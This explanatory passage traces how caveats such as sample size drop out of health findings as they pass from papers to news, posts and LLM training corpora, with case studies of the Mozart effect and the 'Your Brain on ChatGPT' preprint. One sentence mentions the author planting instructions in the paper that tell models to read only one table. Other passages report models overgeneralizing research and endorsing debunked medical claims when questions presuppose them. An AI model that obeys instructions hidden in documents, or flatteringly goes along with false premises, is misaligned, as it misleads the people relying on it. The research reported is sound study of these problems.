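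Twenty-one volunteers with graduate training in health or quantitative research graded the papers. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, and a third made the final decision. They rated how well the study could support a causal conclusion on a five-point scale, with the top grade for studies close to an ideal randomized trial. They also rated the causal wording of the paper and the news article as weak, moderate or strong, and then judged whether it was too strong.

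Reviewers graded causal strength as high or very high in only three of the 50 studies (6%) and as low or very low in 70%. They rated the causal wording as strong in 20% of the papers and 44% of the news articles. Journalists used stronger wording than the paper in 55% of cases, matched it in 39% and toned it down in 6%. The 58% misreporting figure combines errors about the question, results, intervention and population, so it can't be used to estimate how often journalists get the population wrong.

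The paper's abstract differs from its results section on two points, which is a good reason to read both. In the abstract, the 64 news articles account for 68% of Facebook shares and 45% of Twitter shares, but in the results section those figures cover all 231 articles screened. The abstract also describes 48% of news articles as too strongly worded for the evidence, but in the results section they are too strongly worded relative to the paper. When Haber and colleagues compared the wording grades with the grades for causal strength, 42% of papers and 67% of news articles overstated the evidence. The problem may therefore be worse than the better-known figures of 34% and 48% suggest.

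Few of these studies were small. The median sample was about 5,100 people, and three quarters of the studies had more than 326. Reviewers most often had serious concerns about confounding (other differences between the groups that might explain the result), in 54% of papers, and generalizability, in 52%. So the review is strong evidence that widely shared health stories overstate cause and effect, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a study of a few dozen people. It also had no comparison group of little-shared articles. Haber and colleagues expected people to misread their results and listed several conclusions the data do not support, including that the public prefers to share exaggerated findings.

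### Whether caveats cost coverage

Press officers and researchers may leave out caveats because they fear that journalists will ignore a cautious release. Observational evidence gives little support for this fear. In the 2014 study, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to news coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 2016 study of journals, 34% of releases with exaggerated advice received coverage, compared with 53% of the others. Neither comparison establishes whether caution reduces coverage, because press officers may add caveats only when they already expect a story to do well.

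Adams and colleagues' randomized trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, measured news coverage as well as wording. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 releases just before publication. For each release, the researchers randomly chose one of four suggestions to make: wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a sentence on what the study could show about cause and effect, both, or only a trivial change such as "drink" for "beverage". Press officers could refuse the suggestions.

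Journalists covered 55% of the press releases whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate wording. They covered 53% of the releases assigned a caveat and 56% of the rest, a difference compatible with chance. Among the releases as finally issued, 66% of those with a caveat received coverage, compared with 52% of those without. These last two groups weren't randomly assigned, so the difference doesn't show that caveats attract journalists.

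The trial was a weaker test than it sounds, because press officers rejected many of the suggestions and many added caveats unprompted. A sentence about causation appeared in 40% of the releases assigned one and 17% of the others. If such a sentence cut a release's chance of coverage by ten percentage points, the two groups would differ by only about two points, which a trial of this size could not detect. The suggested sentences were also about causation, and journalists might respond differently to a plain statement that only 40 people took part. None of these studies found that caveats reduced coverage, but a moderate reduction remains possible.

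Press officers may be changing their habits. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of the participating offices' releases on observational studies contained an explicit caveat about causation. During the trial, over 30% of their drafts did before the researchers suggested any changes. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports a decline in causal overstatement after the 2014 study appeared, although the timing alone can't show that the study caused it. The percentages from 2005 and 2011 are therefore a poor guide to recent releases.

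### How readers interpret generics

Headlines usually state the coffee finding as a generic, a claim such as "coffee improves memory" that doesn't specify how many people it applies to. Generics are hard to prove false because people accept them despite exceptions. Clelland and Haigh describe experiments by Cimpian and colleagues with invented animals called lorches. Participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true when fewer than half of lorches had them. Other participants who read the same sentence estimated that more than 90% of lorches had purple feathers. A journalist can therefore defend the coffee headline by pointing to a minority who benefited, while readers assume that nearly everyone does.

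The effect is smaller with real health news. Clelland and Haigh showed 101 adults 18 headlines, each in one of three versions. For example, a participant might see "Plasma therapy helps critically ill Covid-19 patients", the same headline with "helped" instead of "helps", or a version that said "some critically ill Covid-19 patients". Participants rated the importance of the research, guessed how many people had taken part in it, and estimated how widely the result would apply. They rated the generic headlines as slightly more important and more generalizable than those with "some". Changing "helps" to "helped" made no detectable difference.

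In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, including 240 with graduate or professional degrees, to rate 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics on how broadly the finding applied, and versions with "might" or "the study suggests" scored 0.30 points lower. Compared with generics, past-tense versions were rated 0.05 points more credible and hedged versions 0.14 points less credible. These averages include 100 responses from two chatbots, which rated conclusions as more generalizable than laypeople did. Language models also tend to replace qualified claims with generics when they summarize research.

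The two studies may disagree about tense because their participants differed. Psychologists in the 2026 study lowered their ratings for past-tense conclusions by about half a point more than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers by about a quarter of a point more. Both groups also read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did. A psychologist who changes "coffee improves memory" to "coffee improved memory" may believe that the verb limits the claim to the students in the experiment. Other psychologists will probably read it that way, but people reading the headline may not notice the difference.

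## Following the claim through posts and reposts

Finding out which retelling of the coffee claim first left out the 40 students requires reconstructing the chain of retellings from the surviving copies. The reconstruction also shows how many of those copies are independent of one another.

### Rebuilding a retelling chain

Someone tracing a claim can search for its exact wording in quotation marks and move the date limit back until no results appear. Search engines often show when a page was last edited instead of when it first appeared, so it helps to check the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. Users delete posts, and some platforms hide posts from search engines, so the earliest copy found may not be the first.

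The tracer then gives each copy a spreadsheet row recording its date, exact wording, numbers, cited source and surviving caveats. Shared mistakes show which copies are related. Two writers who correctly give the sample size as 40 may both have read the paper, but if both give it as 46, their pages probably have a common source, because two people are unlikely to make the same slip independently. Scholars of ancient manuscripts use this reasoning to work out which scribe copied from which. An odd phrase, such as "coffee turbocharges recall", is as useful as a wrong number. A mistake that many writers would make, such as calling every participant a student, is poor evidence of copying.

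Dates usually show who copied whom. When they don't, extra mistakes can help. If one page mentions the 46 students and another mentions them but also names the wrong university, the second writer probably copied the first.

Within each group, the tracer looks for the last copy that has a caveat and the next one that lacks it. If a news story mentions the 40 students and the earliest post based on it doesn't, the number disappeared somewhere between the two. The person who wrote the post may not have removed it, because other copies may have come in between.

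The list of cited sources can also reveal circular sourcing, in which pages cite one another and none leads to data. The tracer follows each citation to the next page until it ends at a study or returns to a page already visited. Suppose a Wikipedia article cites a 2024 news story for the coffee claim, but the article's edit history shows the claim was already there in 2022. The journalist may well have taken it from Wikipedia.

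Newspapers can attribute a figure to a study that never existed. Spalding (2022), in *Viral Thread Reveals How COVID Misinformation Gets Into Top News Outlets*, describes how an Irish Times journalist used data from Ireland's Health Protection Surveillance Centre to calculate that one in 1,000 Covid cases came from outdoor settings. The journalist asked Orla Hegarty, a professor of architecture, to comment on the figure. She replied that the data covered only outbreaks, and that most cases had no connection to an outbreak. The article still included the figure. British newspapers then attributed it to "a study", and it later appeared in academic papers and in the *British Medical Journal*. Spalding relies on Hegarty's own account of these events. If it is right, a newspaper can now cite an academic paper for a figure that a journalist calculated.

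### How quickly a caveat disappears

Suppose that everyone who retells the coffee finding keeps the sample size with probability *p*. After *n* retellings, the share of copies that still have it is:

share = *p*ⁿ

If *p* is 0.7, the share is 70% after one retelling, 49% after two and 17% after five. After ten it is below 3%.

A value of 0.7 is realistic for at least one step. Winters and colleagues found that when a press release included the sample size, news stories did too 75% of the time. At that rate, the sample size would remain in 24% of cases after five steps. The stories included limitations only 48% of the time, a rate that would leave them in less than 3% of cases after five steps. Nobody has shown that later steps, such as from a news story to a post, have similar rates.

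The calculation assumes that *p* is the same at every step, that each person copies only the previous version, and that nobody restores the sample size. In practice, a repost is an exact copy, so *p* is close to 1, but someone who shortens a story to a caption may drop almost everything. Claims also branch, so some copies are fewer steps from the paper than others. If half the copies were one step away and half were five, about 43% would still have the sample size.

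If a page doesn't mention the 40 students, a writer working from it can recover that number only by going back to the paper or to an earlier copy that still has it. If one writer in ten returns to the paper at each step, and *p* is still 0.7, the share levels off at about 19% instead of approaching zero. If half of them do, it levels off at about 54%.

### Details fade faster than impressions

Experiments with chains of people give some idea of how realistic this is. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people discuss triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety was in dispute. The first person in each of 15 chains received information from media articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed it with a second person, who talked to a third, and so on, for up to ten people. The researchers tracked 61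 possible units of information through the conversations.

In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 units. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the last, all of them distorted. Participants also introduced seven new units, two of which survived to the end. Across all the chains, the chance of losing a unit was high at the first two positions and then settled at about 0.2. At that rate, 13 units would shrink to about two over the remaining eight steps, close to the three observed. A constant probability therefore fits the later losses fairly well but underestimates the early ones.

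The chains' messages also became less alike. On average, 53% of the units in one chain's message were missing from another's at the first position, and 87% were missing by the tenth. This supports grouping copies by their peculiarities, because separate chains rarely end up with the same details.

People's overall impression of the risk was preserved much better than the details. Positive sentences about triclosan disappeared faster than negative ones, so the messages became more alarming. People who considered triclosan riskier tended to leave out more of the reassuring sentences, though this correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners' opinions moved toward the tone of the message they heard, with a correlation of 0.55. In computer simulations based on these results, a balanced message passed among worried people soon came to reflect their worries.

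Moussaïd and colleagues found no significant difference in how often participants lost each kind of information the researchers had coded, so none of this shows that caveats are especially likely to be lost. Participants also spoke from memory, so the experiment is a better model of a conversation, or of a post written from memory, than of a copied paragraph.

### Why few people miss the sample size

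Readers may not notice a missing sample size, because they make little use of it when it is there. UNSW's *Size matters* describes six experiments by Siran Zhan and Krishna Savani with 3,914 participants. Varying the sample size by factors of 50, 100 and 400 made little difference to people's judgments. With a sample of three, average confidence in the result was 6.6 out of 10. Statistics students and senior executives ignored the sample size just as much as the public did.

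UNSW gives no confidence score for the larger samples, so the 6.6 shows that people trust tiny samples but not how much more they trust big ones. Still, the result suggests that keeping "in a study of 40 students" in a post won't make readers much more cautious. Zhan recommends adding a plain-language description of how strong the evidence is. For the coffee study, that might be "too small to show whether coffee helps".

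Repetition makes a claim even more convincing. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students in three sessions, two weeks apart, to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true. Ratings rose for the statements that appeared in every session but not for the others. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found the effect even for statements that contradicted what participants already knew.

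The increase in the 1977 experiment was only about half a point on a seven-point scale, so repetition shifts belief but doesn't determine it. It can do this without adding any evidence. A reader who sees the coffee claim on five pages that all copied one news story has still seen evidence from only one study.

### Whether falsehood spreads faster

In 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral published a well-known study in *Science* of how true and false stories spread on Twitter. They examined about 126,000 cascades, each an original tweet and its retweets, of stories that fact-checking organizations had investigated. Falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than the truth, and true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The pattern held when the researchers removed automated accounts. False stories were more novel, which may be why people shared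 them more.

Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalyzed the data in 2021 and reached a more limited conclusion. Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones, and when they compared true and false cascades of the same size, almost all the differences in structure disappeared. False stories still produced larger cascades, which suggests that people are somewhat more likely to pass them on, but true and false stories seem to spread in much the same way.

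Another objection is that fact-checkers investigate claims that are already circulating and look doubtful, so the true stories they confirm may not resemble ordinary accurate news. Vosoughi and colleagues tested this by having students fact-check a second sample of about 13,000 cascades, and found a similar pattern. This makes selection by fact-checkers a less likely explanation, at least for Twitter before 2018.

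"Falsehood spreads faster" is a poor guide to science factoids. A claim such as "coffee improves memory" is unsettled, so it can't be classed as true or false. Retweets are exact copies, so counting them can't show where a caveat disappeared. The computational studies described earlier, including the analysis of 1.1 million paired findings, do compare the wording of papers with that of news stories and tweets. They pair each retelling with the paper it describes, so they show how much the claim changed but not whether the person who tweeted it had read the paper or only a news story.

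### The Mozart effect

In 1993 Frances Rauscher, Gordon Shaw and Katherine Ky reported in *Nature* that 36 college students did better on spatial tasks after listening to a Mozart sonata for ten minutes than after relaxation instructions or silence. The gain was temporary and equivalent to 8 or 9 IQ points. Within a few years, many people believed that classical music makes babies more intelligent.

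Bangerter and Heath (2004), in *The Mozart effect*, followed the change through 478 articles in the 50 largest American newspapers between October 1993 and July 2002. The share of articles that mentioned college students fell from 80% in 1994 to around 30% after 2000. Mentions of babies rose from zero in 1995 to 55% in 1999. From 1997 onward, more articles mentioned babies than college students, although no research had linked music to intelligence in infants.

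These percentages come from keyword searches, so they include articles that made fun of the idea. Bangerter and Heath acknowledge that not every article mentioning babies claimed scientists had studied them. They reasonably take the mentions as a sign of whom people thought the finding was relevant to.

Part of the shift seems to have come from confusing the listening experiment with other studies Rauscher led, in which piano lessons improved preschoolers' spatial reasoning. In December 1995 a *Newsday* article described the listening experiment as though preschoolers had taken part in it. The claim about babies can't have come from a similar mix-up, because there was no infant study to confuse with the original. In 2000 a *South China Morning Post* article attributed the benefits of hearing Mozart in the womb to "studies conducted in the West", without identifying them.

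The claim changed before it became widely popular. The shift from students to children and babies was fastest between 1994 and 1997, but coverage increased more than twentyfold only around the end of that period, when Don Campbell published a popular book on the Mozart effect and Georgia passed a bill to give classical CDs to new mothers. In 1993, newspapers cited the study seven times, about as often as other *Nature* reports from the same weeks. Those seven citations were only 9% of the study's total, whereas the other reports received 90% of their newspaper citations that year. Someone tracing the claim who searched only the months after publication would have found accurate reports and missed most of its spread.

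Bangerter and Heath suggest that the idea spread because it offered anxious parents something to do. Across 34 states, newspapers covered it more in those with relatively low teachers' pay, poor test scores and low school spending. Bangerter and Heath did not measure anxiety itself, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

The largest burst of coverage came in late 1999, when a meta-analysis of 16 studies found a negligible effect. Anyone using article counts to measure the claim's popularity would wrongly conclude that it was most popular when it was being refuted. Coverage then declined, although Bangerter and Heath note that this might have happened even without the refutation, because a claim that everyone has heard is no longer news.

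### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

A more recent case began on June 10, 2025, when researchers led by Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab posted *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann et al., 2025), a 206-page preprint. They had 54 people write essays in three sessions. Eighteen used ChatGPT each time, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Only 18 people completed a fourth session, in which people from the ChatGPT group wrote without it and people who had written unaided used it.

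The researchers recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and measured connectivity, meaning how closely the signals at different electrodes were related. Connectivity was weakest among the ChatGPT users, who also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. People who stopped using ChatGPT in the fourth session still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands.

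The study was small for such a long list of results. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that it needed about 159 participants to meet the demanding standard of a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Under the same assumptions, the conventional 80% chance requires about 100 participants, and the study's 54 participants gave it a chance of roughly 50%. The fourth session had much less statistical power. If its 18 participants were evenly split, a simple comparison of the two groups would need a difference of about *d* = 1 to be statistically significant.

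Some of the confusion started in the paper. Stanković and colleagues point out that its results and discussion sections contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. The discussion also says the people who wrote unaided were more satisfied with their essays, although their satisfaction ratings never reached those of the search-engine group. The claim about satisfaction then appeared in Chow's *Time* article, *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills* (2025). Someone who checked the article only against the discussion would conclude that Chow had reported the finding correctly.

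The researchers tried to correct the coverage with *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2025). They ask journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot" and "damage", because the paper does not use them. They also object to "brain scans" and "terrifying findings". Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, quoted part of this request on June 21, so it was online within eleven days of the preprint.

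On the website *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) call the conclusions preliminary and list limitations, including the small number of participants and their recruitment from a few neighboring institutions. They also word the site's summary more cautiously than the preprint, calling for research into "any potential changes in learning skills" where the preprint refers to a "likely decrease". People who had already copied the stronger wording would not have seen the change.

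Kosmyna said in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that the study did not show "dumbness in the brain" and could not answer questions about long-term use. But she told Chow that she had released it before peer review because she feared that policymakers would introduce "GPT kindergarten", and that developing brains were at the highest risk. Chow then wrote that the paper suggested a danger to learning "especially for younger users", although the participants were between 18 and 39. The Mozart claim was also extended from young adults to children, but this time the lead researcher helped to extend it.

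Her employer, the MIT Media Lab, was inconsistent too. It celebrated the attention from CNN, *The New Yorker* and other outlets in *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage*, but later stopped giving interviews about the study. Its head of communications told Refractor that the lab does not promote research that hasn't been peer-reviewed or formally published.

Several viral versions share the phrase "the first brain scan study". Dataconomy quotes a post from Evolving AI, an account with three million followers, announcing "the first brain scan study of ChatGPT users" and its "terrifying" results. The newsletter writer todatabeyond uses almost the same wording in the title *MIT just Published the First Brain Scan Study of ChatGPT Users*, and Geeks Around Globe repeats the phrase but replaces "terrifying" with "disturbing". The phrase is unlikely to have come from the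 researchers, who objected to the term "brain scans" and described their experiment only as one of the first of its kind. These versions probably share a source, but identifying it would require the posts' timestamps.

Geeks Around Globe and AIgazine also both report a "47%" fall in brain connectivity. The figure seems to come from one EEG frequency band, in which the preprint counts 79 significant connections for the people without tools and 42, or 47% fewer, for the ChatGPT users. But the researchers counted a connection when it was significantly stronger in one group than in the other. As Stanković and colleagues explain, a group with fewer such connections does not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Calling the difference a "drop" is also misleading, because it compares different people, not the same people before and after using ChatGPT.

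Shaikh wrote in *This is what ChatGPT is doing to your brain* that 83% of ChatGPT users could not recall a line of their own essays. In a group of 18, that is 15 people. Geeks Around Globe gives the figure as 83.3% but reports 140 participants in total. Three roughly equal groups would then have 46 or 47 people each, and no whole number of people out of 46 or 47 comes to 83.3%. Readers can sometimes use a percentage this way to detect a wrong sample size without seeing the paper.

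| Version | Participants | Finding | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow | 54 people aged 18 to 39 | ChatGPT could harm learning, especially in younger users | The study included no children |
| AIgazine | 54 people | Brain connectivity was 47% lower | A count of connections became a measure of their strength |
| Geeks Around Globe | 140 students | Brain connectivity dropped by 47% | The sample size is wrong, and nobody measured a drop |
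| Computing's *ChatGPT is making you dumber* | People who regularly use chatbots | The study "proved" an effect of prolonged use | One essay-writing experiment became a fact about chatbot users in general |

Careful writers also introduced mistakes. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* argues against the panic but describes the participants, most of whom were students, as "54 Boston-based academics". The Irish Times' *How AI and social media contribute to 'brain rot'* (2025) mentions the 54 participants and the small sample, but its headline uses "brain rot", a term the researchers had asked journalists to avoid.

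Corrections can help date a copy. On June 23 *Time* removed from Chow's article a false claim that the paper did not specify which version of ChatGPT the participants used. A blog that repeats this claim probably descends from the uncorrected article. Chow also reports that some social media users posted summaries written by language models, and that Kosmyna had planted instructions in the paper telling models to read only one table. A post that covers only that table may therefore come from someone who never opened the paper.

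Even sensational versions kept the figure of 54 participants surprisingly often. They were more likely to leave out that 18 people were behind the claim that the effects continue after someone stops using ChatGPT. Chow describes the last session as though all the participants had returned for it. More than a year later, Betts (2026), in *Scientists Scanned ChatGPT Users' Brains In A Groundbreaking Study*, still told readers that language models affect how people think "even after we stop using the tech", under a headline that called the results horrifying. In December 2026 Coirault, in *Cette étude du MIT est accablante*, told French readers that ChatGPT was making them stupid, apparently on the basis of the same study.

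Researchers who cite the preprint differ just as much in the details they include. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) gives both the 54 participants and the 18 in the last session. *PAUSE* (2026) gives the 54 and identifies the work as a preprint, but omits the 18 when it reports the lingering effects. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes the loss of recall and understanding as "demonstrated experimentally" and gives no sample size in that passage.

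*Prober.ai* (2026) also reports that the effect persisted when participants were told to use ChatGPT as a "thinking partner", but neither the preprint's abstract nor the researchers' website describes any such instruction. If later papers repeat this detail, it probably came from *Prober.ai* or its source.

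## Finding the claim in training data

Rebuilding a retelling chain produces a list of posts, news stories and web pages that repeat the coffee claim. A model could have learned the claim only from copies in its training corpus, and developers discard most of the web before training. The next step is to find out which copies got in, how many, and whether any mentioned the 40 students.

### How posts reach a corpus

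Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, so an Instagram caption about coffee usually enters a corpus only after someone repeats it on an open page. Such pages are common in the archive, where Stoltz and colleagues list Blogspot, Wikipedia and Fandom (which hosts fan-written wikis) among the most frequent sites in December 2025. News stories are a less reliable route. In 2023 *The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove 16 million articles, although an investigator for *The Atlantic* later reported that many still seemed to be there.

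Claims can also reach training data more directly through Reddit. In 2019 OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its GPT-2 model, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. WebText contained the linked pages but not the Reddit discussions, so a comment pointing out that the coffee study had only 40 participants would have been left out.

Later developers trained classifiers to recognize pages that resembled those linked on Reddit, and used them to decide which other pages to keep. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) reproduced one of these filters in *AboutMe* and applied it to pages from millions of websites. When they kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, 32% of the pages from news and media sites remained. A news story about coffee would have been roughly three times as likely to be kept as the average page.

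Some developers train on the Reddit posts themselves. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, about 3% of which come from roughly 377 million Reddit posts and comments written between 2005 and 2023. Reddit has also licensed its content to Google and OpenAI since 2024. Neither company says which posts it trains on, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular thread about coffee was included.

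### What Dolma's filters remove

Soldaini and colleagues dropped Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters and those with fewer than three votes (upvotes minus downvotes). They also dropped opening posts shorter than 400 characters, anything authors had deleted or moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult forums.

The filters keep long posts, but they keep long comments only if other users liked them. They would remove a comment that said only "Coffee improves memory", which is 22 characters, and a reply that said "this was only 40 students". Many factoids on Reddit consist of a title and a link, and Reddit limits titles to 300 characters, so the filters would normally remove those too. A popular two-paragraph comment explaining how coffee improves memory would pass.

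The format of the data can also separate a claim from its correction. In Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues stored each comment and opening post as a separate document, because small models trained this way did better on tests than models trained on whole threads. A long, popular correction may therefore be in the dataset with nothing to show which post it corrects.

Web pages went through different filters, one of which removes paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. That would include most headlines and many list items. This filter may help caveats survive, because it would remove the headline "Coffee improves memory" but keep the story below it, where a journalist is more likely to mention the 40 students. But it would also keep a list of coffee facts written in full sentences.

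Dolma's web filters also remove repeated URLs, identical documents and identical paragraphs. They should therefore remove most copies of an agency story that fifty newspapers print word for word, but if fifty bloggers each reword the story, all fifty posts remain.

### A classifier trained on simple explanations

Many newer corpora also use a quality classifier, a small program that scores each page so that developers can discard low-scoring pages. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained an influential one on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses, and from high-scoring posts in Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were a random sample of ordinary web pages. Li and colleagues then kept the 10% of pages that scored highest.

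They chose these examples because the resulting models performed well. On a set of 22 tasks, a model trained on the selected pages scored 41.0, compared with 37.5 when the good examples were a more conventional mix of Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books. The classifier works from words and pairs of neighboring words, and cannot check whether a statement is true.

Other developers have adopted the classifier. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo 2 models on the pages it selected. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines it with a second classifier. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, call it widely used.

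A classifier trained on simple explanations might well score a friendly account of why coffee helps memory higher than a methods section describing 40 students. This is a plausible inference from the training examples rather than a measured result. Researchers could test it by scoring the paper, press release, news story and blog posts for each of a few hundred findings and comparing how many of each type reach the top 10%. They could also score the same passage with and without its sample size to see whether the caveat itself affects the score.

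Some evidence suggests that style alone can change a page's score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with three other classifiers, which rate educational value from 0 to 5. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to at least 3, the usual cutoff.

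The rewriting probably changed some of the information as well as the style, and an encyclopedic style is not the same as a simple explanation. The result is some evidence that the DataComp-LM classifier also responds to style, but not that it ranks lay explanations above technical ones. Ma and colleagues found that the classifier responds to subject matter. It discards so many pages about programming that models trained on the remaining pages are worse at code.

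### What corpora contained by 2026

Even if quality classifiers do discard technical web pages, research papers can enter a corpus separately. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Dolma 3 Mix, a successor to Dolma that includes a large new collection of academic PDFs. Researchers were still training on the mix in November 2026, when *SwaFlow* (2026) listed each source's share.

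| Source | Dolma (2024) | Dolma 3 Mix (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 81% | 76% |
| Code | 13% | 7% |
| Scientific papers | 2% | 14% |
| Reddit | 3% | No separate source |
| Math web pages | No separate source | 3% |
| Books | 0.2% | No separate source |
| Encyclopedias | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The psychologist's paper is therefore more likely to be in a recent corpus than in an older one, if it is free to read online. But it would be one document, against perhaps thousands of web pages repeating the claim without the sample size. Models still learn the claim mainly from those pages. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares the corpora of open models, including Olmo 3, SmolLM3 and Marin. Olmo 3's has the smallest share of general web text, at 77%.

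Reddit is no longer a separate source in either Dolma 3 Mix or the OLMo 2 corpus. Some Reddit pages may still be in the Common Crawl portion, and posts from the subreddit "Explain Like I'm Five" were used to help select the web pages in the OLMo 2 corpus.

### Searching an open corpus

Three free tools can search corpora that are too large to download and read. What's In My Big Data counts and retrieves documents that contain chosen keywords. Infini-gram counts exact phrases of any length, so it is useful for finding a distinctive wording or a wrong sample size that links several copies of a claim. OLMoTrace takes an answer from one of the Allen Institute's models and finds passages in the training data that match it word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but not that the document produced the answer.

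For the coffee claim, a search could go as follows:

1. **Choose the corpus.** It has to be the version that developers used for the model in question, and it has to be recent enough. The web pages behind DataComp-LM all date from before 2023, so they can't include anything about the 2025 study of ChatGPT and essay writing. Later stages need searching too. Olmo 3, for example, went through another 100 billion tokens of selected text after its main training, followed by example conversations.
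2. **Choose keywords.** "Coffee" and "memory" will miss pages that say "caffeine" and "recall", and will find café reviews that mention fond memories.
3. **Sample the matches.** Requiring the keywords to be close together removes many irrelevant pages. The sample should be random, because the first results may all come from one website.
4. **Label each document.** It may support the claim, oppose it or do neither. For a factoid, a further label is needed for documents that support the claim but mention the sample size or another caveat.
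5. **Count duplicates both ways.** The total shows how often a model could have read the claim. The number of distinct texts is a better guide to how many people wrote about it, although several may still derive from one story.

The total still only approximates what a model was trained on. *OLMo-Detect* reports that the largest OLMo 2 model made one and a half passes through its corpus, so it trained on some pages twice. The *SwaFlow* models that were trained on two trillion tokens used only about a third of Dolma 3 Mix.

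### Twelve disputed medical claims

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) used a similar procedure in *Diagnosing our datasets* to compare the contents of training corpora with model outputs. They searched Dolma, C4 and RedPajama for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, then questioned a model associated with each corpus (OLMo Instruct, Flan-T5 and Alpaca, respectively). The match is less exact for Alpaca because it derives from Meta's LLaMA, and RedPajama is a reconstruction of LLaMA's unreleased training data.

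For each claim, they collected all the documents that contained both keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and looked for those in which the two appeared within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, labeled up to 100 of these as supporting the claim, opposing it or unknown. The support ratio is the share of supporting documents among those that take a side:

*R* = *s* / (*s* + *a*)

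Here *s* is the number of labeled documents that support the claim and *a* is the number against it. The estimated number of supporting documents in the whole corpus is:

*N* = *s* / (*s* + *a* + *u*) × *c* × *T*

The term *u* is the number of unknown documents, *c* is the share of examined documents in which the keywords were close together, and *T* is the number of documents that contain both keywords.

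Suppose 200,000 documents mention both coffee and memory, and the words are close together in 10% of those examined. If 30 of 100 labeled documents support the claim, 20 oppose it and 50 do neither, the support ratio is 30/50, or 60%. The estimated number of supporting documents is 0.3 × 0.1 × 200,000, or 6,000. Irrelevant documents lower this estimate but don't affect the support ratio.

The table gives the results for Dolma. The number of opposing documents follows from the other two figures, so it is only approximate.

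| Claim | Supporting documents | Opposing documents | Support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 100,000 | 31% |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 27,000 | 63,000 | 30% |
| Gerson therapy, a special diet, treats cancer | 7,200 | 6,600 | 52% |
| 5G causes COVID | 7,000 | 47,000 | 13% |
| Fluoridated water causes cancer | 5,000 | 3,200 | 61% |
| Antiperspirants cause breast cancer | 1,800 | 2,400 | 43% |
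| Chelation therapy treats autism | 990 | 3,300 | 23% |
| Chelation therapy treats cancer | 780 | 3,100 | 20% |
| Masks reduce oxygen levels | 390 | 950 | 29% |
| Magnets relieve arthritis | 330 | 170 | 66% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 330 | 8,000 | 4% |
| MMS, a bleach solution, treats autism | 120 | 1,900 | 6% |

A ratio based on 100 documents has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and a wider one if many of the documents were neutral. The gap between 31% for vaccines and 66% for magnets is too large to come from sampling error, but the order of claims with similar ratios could easily be wrong.

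Documents can also oppose a true claim. In Dolma, 17% of the documents that took a side on whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is safe and effective were against it, mostly because of personal anecdotes.

### Direct and presupposing questions

Jia and colleagues asked about each claim with a direct question ("Is there any evidence that chelation therapy treats cancer?") and a presupposing question, which took the claim for granted ("How does chelation therapy treat cancer?"). They put both to the three models above and to Llama 3.1, whose training corpus Meta has not released.

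| Answer | Direct question | Presupposing question |
|---|---|---|
| Denied the claim | 85% | 54% |
| Neutral | 4% | 13% |
| Supported the claim | 10% | 31% |

With 12 claims and four models, there were 48 answers to each kind of question, so the number that supported a claim rose from about five to about 15. Models with additional medical training also supported the claim in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to questions that presupposed it.

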